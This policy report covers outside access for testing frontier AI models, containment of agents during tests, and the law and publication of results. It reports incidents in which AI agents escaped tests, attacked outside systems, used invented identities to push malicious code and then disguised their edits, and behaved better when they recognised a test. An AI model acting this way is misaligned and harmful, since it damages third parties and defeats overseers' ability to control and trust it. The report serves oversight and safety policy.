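*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three levels to make terms of access easier to compare. With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the responses. Grey-box access adds a limited view inside the model, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and lets testers train it on their own data. White-box access lets them see and change all of its internal workings.

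| Level | Model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including reduced-safeguard versions and checkpoints | The developer's standing instructions to the model, topics in the training data, a list of safeguards and how well they work | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box | As AL1, plus technical settings and a detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
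| AL3 | White-box | As AL2, plus full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 now without much risk to their security. They suggest AL3 for models far more capable than earlier ones, or when the decision to release depends on the test.

### How poor access gives wrong results

Testers without access to a version of the model with reduced safeguards can mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge. The model's written reasoning can help them tell the difference, because it may show the model working out an answer that it then withholds.

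Black-box testers can also miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts. A tester who asks 100 times has about a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need roughly 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance. With grey-box access, she could calculate the answer's likelihood from the probabilities the model gives to its words. This works only if she knows which answer to look for, so it would be less useful for a long cyber-attack that could succeed in many ways.

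Some models behave better when they recognise a test. Apollo Research raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception. Examining a model's internal workings might reveal whether it behaves well only because it suspects a test, but the evidence for this comes mainly from open-weight models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside tester who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

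Testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, according to Charnock and colleagues, because they don't have time to design new tests or repeat the ones that failed. Outside testers had at most a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which might not be enough even for AISI's fastest tier of tests. Rushed testers can also overestimate the danger if they don't have time to discover that a model succeeded because of a fault in the test.

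Developers have reasons to limit access. Long tests can delay a launch and tie up staff. A developer may also keep training the model while outsiders test it, in which case the testers' report describes a version the public will never use. Deeper access makes it easier to steal trade secrets or learn how to defeat the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers or having testers work on site.

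### What governments get

AISI had begun testing models before release by February 2024. It has since described ongoing voluntary work with OpenAI and Anthropic. It expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft that covers high-risk capabilities and safeguards.

AISI's access varies. OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety filters, along with details of how the filters work and where they are weak. Charnock and colleagues cite this as an example of AL2 access. But AISI and Apollo Research, a private organisation, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so being part of a government did not get AISI a longer test in that case.

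CAISI signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said it had also renegotiated the earlier partnerships to match the Trump administration's AI policy. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often give it versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards.

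June's Executive Order 14409 added a separate route, under which developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to models that reach the NSA's classified threshold. Other "trusted partners" receive the model next, and the public after them, so officials might first see it well over a month before its general release. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the order, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, notes that the access also comes with protections for the developer's intellectual property.

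Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so the longest period under the order is about the same as the shortest under AL1. The order sets no minimum. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, pointed out that the order also leaves open when the period starts, whether officials can extend it and what happens when it ends.

The detailed rules might answer these questions, but the White House has kept them secret. It finalised them by early August, and neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company submitted GPT-6 Astra and found the process "productive". Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported that officials briefed only a handful of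 invited companies. Other developers may stay out because they don't know what they would be agreeing to.

### Why companies agree

Developers also benefit from giving governments access. Government testers find weaknesses that a company can fix before launch, and they may know things about attackers that the company does not. Customers also take a favourable result seriously. Some companies would rather deal with one national tester than with many. When CAISI announced its May agreements, the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, argued that the federal government should lead frontier testing, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*.

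Refusing may also hurt a developer. The June order sets no penalty for staying out, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warned in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that companies that do so may be at a disadvantage in seeking government contracts or trusted-partner status. They also noted that the voluntary scheme could lead to stricter federal oversight. A developer might cooperate now in the hope of shaping or avoiding those rules.

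The law does not require developers to give this access. De Mooy argues that officials have no statutory power under the order to make developers hand over models, because a president cannot create such a duty without authority from Congress. She mentions a possible exception, the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence.

The government can, however, cause serious problems for a developer after release. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to stop any foreign national from using Anthropic's Fable 5, after reports that users could bypass the model's safeguards. It gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), and the company disabled the most powerful version. De Mooy said the shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models lasted 19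 days.

Two weeks after the export controls, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of releasing it to everyone. OpenAI said the government had requested this, and Altman called it "bad news". The broad launch came only after the administration approved it in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, argues that the voluntary scheme therefore works like a licence. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also called it a "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's report.

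The government's use of export controls on Anthropic gives other developers a strong reason to agree when officials ask for early access, because they have seen a competitor lose its main product in an afternoon. Private assurers have no comparable way to put pressure on a developer. Export controls do not themselves entitle officials to test a model, however, and OpenAI already had a testing agreement before the government used them on Anthropic.

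### Washington's influence over British access

AISI can lose access even when a developer is willing to cooperate, because the leading companies are American. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which drew on reporting by Politico. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

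Anthropic did not give AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1, saying only certain American organisations could have it. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but said the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. AISI therefore lacked one important model but had not lost access altogether. In April 2024 the British and American institutes had agreed to share access to models.

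The Trump administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report that Reuters relayed in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately responded to Reuters. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published after this report, still listed sharing with foreign governments among the matters that the unpublished American rules left unclear.

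A London testing firm could face the same restriction, while California-based METR might not. For early access to American models, a tester's nationality may matter more than whether it is part of a government.

### The EU's power to demand access

The European Commission has had a stronger legal basis since 2 August 2026, when its powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model to check compliance when the developer's documents do not show whether it has complied, or to investigate serious risks across the EU. It can request access through the developer's systems and ask for source code.

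A developer that fails to provide access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Neither AISI nor CAISI can impose a comparable fine.

The Commission's power is less useful for testing before release. The AI Act regulates companies that put models on the European market, but it does not require them to get the Commission's approval first. A developer could also release a model elsewhere first. So although the Commission can compel a test that AISI would have to request, AISI may see the model earlier.

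Article 92 also allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. A private assurer could in principle be appointed, and its request for access would then have the Commission's legal authority. Of the arrangements described here, this is the clearest way for a government to let a private tester use its power to obtain a model.

### What private testers get

METR and Apollo Research have tested models before release for several years, and developers publish some of their findings in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. METR had access to OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini for about three weeks before their release in April 2025. In another test that year, OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and told it that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. This gave some assurance, but METR could not check the statement against OpenAI's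 full results.

Private testers gained deeper access in 2026, after a security incident at OpenAI. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated and published separate reports on 26 August. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. It could hardly have established this without internal records that OpenAI chose to share.

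METR and Redwood also ran a pilot review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents from 21 July to 11 August. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted the researchers on site and supplied devices that could not leave the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and to let OpenAI redact sensitive information. They could not independently disclose what it had removed.

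Apollo Research negotiated better terms for a project that OpenAI announced in November. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, examining models during training, testing and internal use. If everyone works full time, that is about 17 times the labour METR and Redwood put into their three-week pilot.

| Tester | Subject | Length of access |
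|---|---|---|
| METR | o3 and o4-mini before release | About three weeks |
| AISI and Apollo Research | Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release | Under a week |
| METR and Redwood | OpenAI's monitoring system | Three weeks |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI models in training and internal use | Four months |
| US government | Models covered by the June order | Up to 30 days |

OpenAI still controls much of what Apollo sees. The two must agree in advance which models, periods and questions the work covers. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but not simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo's staff can speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised.

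They also cannot publish what those employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. But Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. METR and Redwood lacked the right to explain the effect of redactions in the summer, so private testers seem able to negotiate better terms.

METR, Transluce and Goodfire are also taking part in the November programme. METR will look for dangerous or unexpected behaviour and decide for itself what to investigate. Transluce will examine OpenAI's safety tests. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, with something close to the white-box access that Charnock and colleagues could not find in January.

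On paper, this goes deeper than anything in CAISI's or AISI's published agreements. But all four organisations depend on OpenAI's consent, and another developer could refuse them access. A government tester can also lose access, as AISI did with Mythos 5.1, but a company risks more by shutting out its own government than by shutting out a non-profit.

### Laws and pledges that could help private assurers

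Lawmakers could give private assurers some of this leverage by requiring developers to use them. How much this helped test for dangerous capabilities would depend on what the assurer had to do, because an audit may involve reading a company's safety procedures without running its model.

Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. Such audits normally check whether a company has followed its own published safety plan. The auditor would need records and interviews, and might have to confirm that the company had tested its models, but would not necessarily repeat the tests. A yearly audit can also come long after a model's release. If a developer launched a model in February and was audited in December, the public would already have been using the model for ten months.

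California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits over harm caused by their models. Certification would be voluntary, but a developer that wanted the protection would have to give a certifier whatever access the certifier required. The bill left each certifier to propose how it would assess risks, so one might insist on dangerous-capability tests while another relied mainly on documents.

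AB 1405, introduced in California the same year, would require auditors to enrol with the state and meet standards of conduct. This might help a developer choose a trustworthy firm, but the bill would not require any developer to hire one, and it does not require tests for dangerous capabilities.

The White House accord that six companies signed in September is voluntary. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci*, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and an independent committee that will judge their compliance is due to meet by 31 January 2027.

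According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has described its duty under the accord as accepting independent assessments of its "safety controls". An auditor could carry out such an assessment by checking that a company tests its models and acts on the results. The accord would create work for assurers, but it does not appear to guarantee them access to an unreleased model or a version with reduced safeguards.

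On 12 September, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators with that much access could run their own tests for dangerous capabilities, but neither pledge was legally binding.

OpenAI's November programme is the first detailed evidence of what its pledge means in practice. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of employee-level access. The restrictions on Apollo support that view, since an OpenAI researcher does not need the company's formal confirmation before relying on a conversation with a colleague. The work includes testing, but it concentrates on whether models would act against their developers and whether safeguards would catch them, so it won't show how much a model could help someone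 make a weapon.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Developers worry that visiting testers will take trade secrets to a rival. If a long cooling-off period kept its staff away from other developers, a small commercial assurer might struggle to work for more than one.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to giving private assurers what they need. The code is voluntary, and Meta has refused to sign it, but signing is a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for serious risks, including chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks. Developers must give these evaluators enough access, information and time. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most of these tests.

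A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed, or if the developer has searched properly and found no suitable evaluator. Under the second exception, a shortage of capable firms would leave developers free to test their own models.

The code probably gives the 30-person London firm its best chance of getting access. If the firm could show that it was qualified, a developer would find it harder to claim that no suitable evaluator existed. The developer could still choose a different firm, and the code leaves room for argument about what counts as "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues think the minimum is AL1, including a version of the model with reduced safeguards. On that reading, the London firm would get about four times as long with a new model as AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

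## Containing the model under test and the legal right to test it

A developer that gives a tester a version of its model with reduced safeguards takes two risks. Somebody could steal or misuse the model. The model could also cause harm by itself, because a realistic cyber test requires giving it tools, which it may use against computers outside the test.

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or testing, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* The article, written by an executive at a security company, says the true number is probably over 80.

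### How testers contain a model

Testers usually run an agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the model can reach. AISI publishes software for building sandboxes in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, so private assurers don't have to start from scratch. A sandbox can still give information away. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent inside one had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research.

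If an agent needs outside connections, testers can restrict it to an allowlist of permitted ones, which might include the developer's server and a store of approved software. The agent could still escape through any permitted connection. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI reduced these connections but kept some for purposes such as logging. It then had other AI agents look for weaknesses, and they found some in almost every remaining service, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI now trains its most capable models with no internet access. Isolating a model this way during a test could weaken elicitation, though local copies of common tools would reduce the problem.

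Monitoring can prevent harm only if it works while the agent is running. Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test or use unexpected internet access. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*.

Testers also need a quick way to shut an agent down. Australian government guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, recommends practising emergency shutdowns and giving agents short-lived credentials that operators can revoke. Stopping the agent may not be enough if it has left accounts or instructions for another agent to find.

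The last control protects the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because a developer can't recall a stolen copy. Testers who use a model on the developer's servers don't hold the weights, but a thief who stole their login could use the reduced-safeguard version until the developer cut off access. White-box tests need stronger protection if they run on the tester's own computers. Cleared premises help keep thieves out, but facility clearance does not show that a firm can contain an agent.

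### AISI's incident in July 2026

AISI had most of these controls available when it lost control of a test. It was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. Staff had given the agents internet access to download tools and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

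| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

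Mythos 5 misbehaved in about 21% of its runs, but that rate is a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents used accounts and files it had left behind. AISI also says most of the actions came from a single agent's sustained effort.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that only human vigilance had prevented harm in several cases. AISI had already given the agents a connection to the outside world, so they reached it without escaping the sandbox.

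AISI identified several causes. The task was hard, and in some runs faulty instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But agents misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions too. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that AISI had not told the agents what they must not do online. Clearer instructions might have helped, but the Australian guidance warns against relying on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards alone. AISI also admitted that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to revisit that decision.

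The institute's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July, up to three days after the behaviour began. Staff then ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour. According to Eastern Eye, AISI reported the incident to the NCSC and the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator.

On 1 October, AISI announced in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made three changes:

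- It had tightened its controls on internet access, which staff must now justify for each evaluation.
- It had introduced monitoring designed to flag or block out-of-scope actions during a run.
- It had reassessed how it designs tests, including checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

The NCSC helped with this work, and AISI was then able to resume most of its testing.

AISI and Anthropic have since disagreed about why newer models behave better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes two explanations: improved training and the models' awareness that they are being tested. If awareness explains the improvement, good behaviour in a test does not justify relaxing the controls.

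### The record of private testers

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own in which Claude models reached outside systems during cyber tests. It blamed a misconfigured environment run by a third party. TechRadar reported that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner left the machines connected to the internet, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation. AISI had chosen to connect its agents, whereas Anthropic and its partner had apparently done so by mistake.

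Irregular took part in tests in which models from Meta and Google entered the systems of outside companies. Eastern Eye reports that Meta has disclosed incidents with its coding model, and TechRadar reports that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. Irregular's involvement does not by itself make it responsible. One organisation may write the task, another control the network and a third supply the model, so each can wrongly assume that another has closed the connection to outside systems. A contract for such a test should name the person who checks that the connection is closed.

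AISI responded faster than the developers did in some of these cases. It published its findings within nine days of the alert, by 6 August, when *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reported them. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach, and a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, according to TechRadar.

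This is weak evidence of a government advantage. AISI may have missed earlier incidents, and it was auditing past tests to check. A fair comparison would also need the number of runs each organisation carried out under similar conditions. AISI made a basic containment mistake that a careful private firm could have avoided, and it planned to have METR, a private body, review the incident independently. The clearest government asset was the NCSC's help with repairs, but security companies sell similar expertise.

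### The ten American practices

On 16 October, three US agencies (CISA, NIST and the NSA) issued a list of ten voluntary practices for testers and developers, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). ExecutiveGov explained that an executive order had told American officials to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". CISA said the guidance was particularly for unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

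The practices deal with "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that break the operator's limits without being told to. Those limits can be implicit, so AISI's July incident would count even though the agents had no explicit list of prohibited actions.

| Practice | What the tester should do | Could a small firm do it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Restrict the agent's tools, access and connections, and build a way to stop it | Yes |
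| 2. Readiness | Run drills, use outside auditors and have senior leaders approve the risk | Yes, at a cost |
| 3. Monitoring | Watch the model, its supporting software, the computer and the network | Mostly, but the developer may withhold the model's reasoning |
| 4. Secure monitors | Test the monitors for weaknesses and keep agents away from the logs | Yes |
| 5. Evidence | Preserve logs, test environments and model weights as needed | Partly, because the developer usually holds the weights |
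| 6. Shutdown | Stop the agent, pause similar ones and revoke any credentials it obtained | Within its own tests |
| 7. Recovery | Rebuild the system and check that the new controls would have caught the incident | Yes, though the developer may have to restore the model |
| 8. Affected parties | Warn people whose systems the agent compromised | Yes, if its contract allows |
| 9. Government | Meet legal reporting duties and volunteer further information | Yes, if its contract allows the voluntary part |
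| 10. The public | Publish details, where appropriate, as early as feasible | Only if the developer agrees |

None of the practices requires government powers or secret knowledge. A commercial assurer's main difficulty would be getting the developer's cooperation, which it should secure in writing before the test. The contract could require the developer to keep a copy of the model after an incident and let the assurer warn victims without waiting for permission.

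Staffing could also be hard for a small firm. To keep one person on watch at all hours, the 30-person London company would need at least five people working ordinary weeks, before allowing for holidays. At £165,000 each, including overheads, they would cost £825,000, or 15% of its £5.5 million budget. It could save money by running risky tests only in office hours, but long tests would then take more days. It could instead rely on automatic shutdown overnight, but long tests would then depend on a monitor that might fail.

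The practices are voluntary, but the National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether an organisation acted reasonably. An assurer that skipped them could then find it harder to defend itself in court.

### Permission to attack a computer

Neither AISI nor a private firm needs special powers for an ordinary cyber test. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by gaining access to a computer when she knows she lacks permission. A tester may let a model attack her own simulated network, or someone else's with the owner's consent. The developer's permission to test the model does not allow an attack on a stranger's server.

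Under the Act, it is also an offence to make a hacking tool intending that somebody will use it in a computer crime, or to supply one believing that somebody probably will. A firm should be within the law if it keeps the attack software a model writes secure, but might not be if it publishes that software.

The law is less clear when an agent attacks an outsider unexpectedly. A tester who neither intended nor foresaw the attack would probably lack the knowledge that the main offences require. A court might be less sympathetic to a tester who had read about the incidents of 2026 and still gave a similar agent open internet access.

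AISI is part of a government department, DSIT, which gives it limited legal protection. GCHQ can obtain warrants under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 to interfere with computers, but AISI cannot apply for them. Courts presume that an Act does not bind the Crown unless it does so expressly or by clear implication, so prosecutors would find it harder to charge DSIT than a company. Individual officials have no general immunity from criminal law. Foreign law may also apply if the agent reaches a computer abroad, though a British state body, unlike a private firm, might claim sovereign immunity in a foreign court.

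In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The government had not yet settled many of the details. If the new duties applied to testers, a firm might have to report an incident that its contract with a developer required it to keep confidential.

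### Dangerous materials and information

Most chemical and biological tests use written questions or harmless proxies, so the tester needs no licence for dangerous materials. Laboratory work may need one, and the licensing rules in the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 apply to officials as well as private scientists, although the Crown cannot be criminally liable under the Act. The Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 requires laboratories to notify the government about the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, and lets police demand better security for them.

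A British firm that repeated the novice trial by Hong and colleagues would probably also have to notify the Health and Safety Executive, because making a virus from a genetic sequence normally counts as genetic modification. It could avoid some of the work by renting space in a university laboratory that already had the right approvals.

No licence would let a firm build a biological or chemical weapon to check whether a model's instructions work, and international treaties forbid governments from doing so too.

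Testers can also face legal trouble over written material. The Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. Genuine safety testing should be a strong excuse, and a contract with AISI would help a firm prove its purpose. Export controls may apply if a British tester sends sensitive technical information to a developer's server abroad. The firm can apply for an export licence, but the government can refuse.

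### Who pays for damage

A state tester can be sued, because the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 makes the Crown liable for many of its employees' civil wrongs, much as a private employer would be. As in a claim against a firm, a victim of an AISI test would have to prove her case, and English courts often refuse compensation for purely financial loss caused by carelessness.

The important difference is that DSIT could absorb a large claim that would probably bankrupt an uninsured firm. Suppose one test in 100 leads to a £10 million claim. The average cost would be £100,000 a test, which would add 18% to the London firm's price of £550,000. If the firm ran ten tests a year, it would have nearly a 10% chance each year of facing at least one such claim, and each claim would be almost twice its annual income.

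An insurer could spread the risk across many firms, but it would have little history on which to base a price. It might exclude tests with open internet access or insist on the ten American practices. The National Law Review predicts that the agencies' definitions will appear in insurance questionnaires and contracts, and advises companies to review their indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses).

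A developer that wanted a test could indemnify the assurer against damage caused by the model, except where the assurer had been careless. If the government commissioned the work, it could instead cover losses above a fixed sum, perhaps £5 million, and an insurer might accept the smaller risk that remained. Neither arrangement would make an unauthorised attack lawful or protect the assurer's staff from prosecution.

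## Independence, publication and the power to act on a result

An insurer deciding whether to cover a company's use of a model needs a test report that it can read and, if necessary, question, and so does a customer or a regulator. Secret knowledge can make a test more accurate, but it can also make the report harder for a commercial assurer to sell, because the report loses much of its value if the assurer cannot show how it reached its conclusion.

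### What testers can release from a secret test

A tester with classified help might find that a model would make it much easier for an amateur to produce a weapon. Publishing the tasks would show everyone which steps are hard, but she could still release something less revealing.

A rating such as "high" is simple, and an insurer could write it into a policy. But it doesn't show readers how close the model came to "moderate", or whether the tester drew the line in the right place. Before it receives a model, AISI documents its methods and the headline claims it expects to make. A tester could likewise set her threshold beforehand, lodge it with a trusted outsider, and later prove that she had not moved it. She would still have to persuade people that the threshold was sensible.

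Readers learn more from a comparison, because they may already know one of the models. CAISI published one in 2025, covering three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American ones. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had built with universities and other agencies, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The Commerce Secretary, whose department ran the test, announced that "American AI dominates", which gave outsiders good reason to check the results. They could rerun the public benchmarks, and matching results would give them some reason to trust the private ones.

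The tester could also send a confidential report to the developer, who could then fix the problem. The public would learn only what the developer chose to disclose. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found, but none that CAISI found.

Even a confidential report can be hard to write, because an official may know only from secret information that a model's answer is dangerous, and the developer's engineers may not be allowed to hear that information. In 2024 AISI was still working out how to disclose findings that might relate to national security.

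### Why AISI does not certify models

When the UK government set up AISI, it said the institute would not certify models as safe or be responsible for release decisions. In 2024 AISI said it did not certify models because the science was "too nascent" to provide confident assurance that a system is safe. It said an independent evaluation gives a snapshot of a system's abilities and weaknesses and can encourage developers to improve safety.

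A model's failure in a test proves little about what it can do. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of failing ten attempts in a row, and a user with better tools might succeed more often. A certificate could also go out of date when the developer connects the model to new software. Testers and developers don't yet share a standard for which abilities are unacceptable and what a developer must do about them.

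A private assurer relies on the same science as a government tester, usually with less information, so it has no better basis for issuing a certificate. It can sell a narrower statement, for example that Claude Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. An insurer could use such results to compare models, as long as nobody treated them as a promise of safety.

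### CAISI's halt to publication

According to the Congressional Research Service, CAISI's early agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency, so the public saw results only when officials chose to release them. Officials became less willing to do so in 2026, when the Commerce Department removed the web page announcing CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI within a week of the announcement (Reuters, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026).

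In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put Executive Order 14409 into effect, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models for the government. OpenAI and other companies urged officials to preserve CAISI's powers.

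The order's main deadlines passed on 1 August, but CAISI had still not resumed publishing its own assessments of particular models when the Associated Press reported on the halt on 8 November. Those assessments are what a buyer or insurer would most want to read. During the halt, CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July, and NIST kept publishing guidance on testing methods.

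Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. That month five Democratic senators also requested an unclassified explanation of how the administration limits access to advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. In October Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Mike Rounds urged the White House to give CAISI enough money and expertise to keep up with new models. They also wanted qualified third parties to test alongside the government, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

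Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, while others thought the arrangement might bring CAISI more influence and money. The article gives no example of an altered finding. But when a testing body stops publishing, outsiders cannot tell whether a model passed or failed.

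Government testers had trouble publishing results before Trump's second term. In October 2024, about 40 researchers at a NIST exercise found 139 new ways round the safeguards of several AI systems. NIST never published the results. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* relays a WIRED report that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming administration. A former NIST employee said that releasing similar studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too.

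AISI has published much more than CAISI, including an account of its own failure in July. But it is part of DSIT, which also promotes Britain's AI industry, so it could come under similar pressure.

### The NSA's double role and the case for secrecy

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for dangerous cyber capabilities and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark contains a mistake, no outside expert can catch it. The federation wants federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, to provide that check.

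Under the order's text in the Federal Register, the Treasury and CISA help set the threshold, which weakens the first half of this objection. But both belong to the same government as the NSA, so their involvement is not outside validation.

A developer cannot avoid the label by staying out of the voluntary programme, as Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). According to Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, the order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress, gives the Government Accountability Office no role and offers no way to obtain the criteria or results through freedom of information requests. Congress's intelligence committees can question the NSA in private, but an insurer would have to trust what the agency told it.

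Some of this secrecy is justified. AISI handles information about how to misuse models and remove their safeguards, as well as developers' trade secrets. It also wants developers to promise not to log its tests, because a developer that kept the questions might train a model on them. Publishing a weakness before the developer has fixed it could help criminals choose which model to use.

These reasons justify hiding the tasks, the answers and, for a while, any unrepaired weakness. They are much weaker reasons to hide how many models reached the threshold or how often two teams of testers agreed. As a compromise, De Mooy proposes that the government keep its tests classified but publish a simple screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

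### Conflicts of interest among private testers

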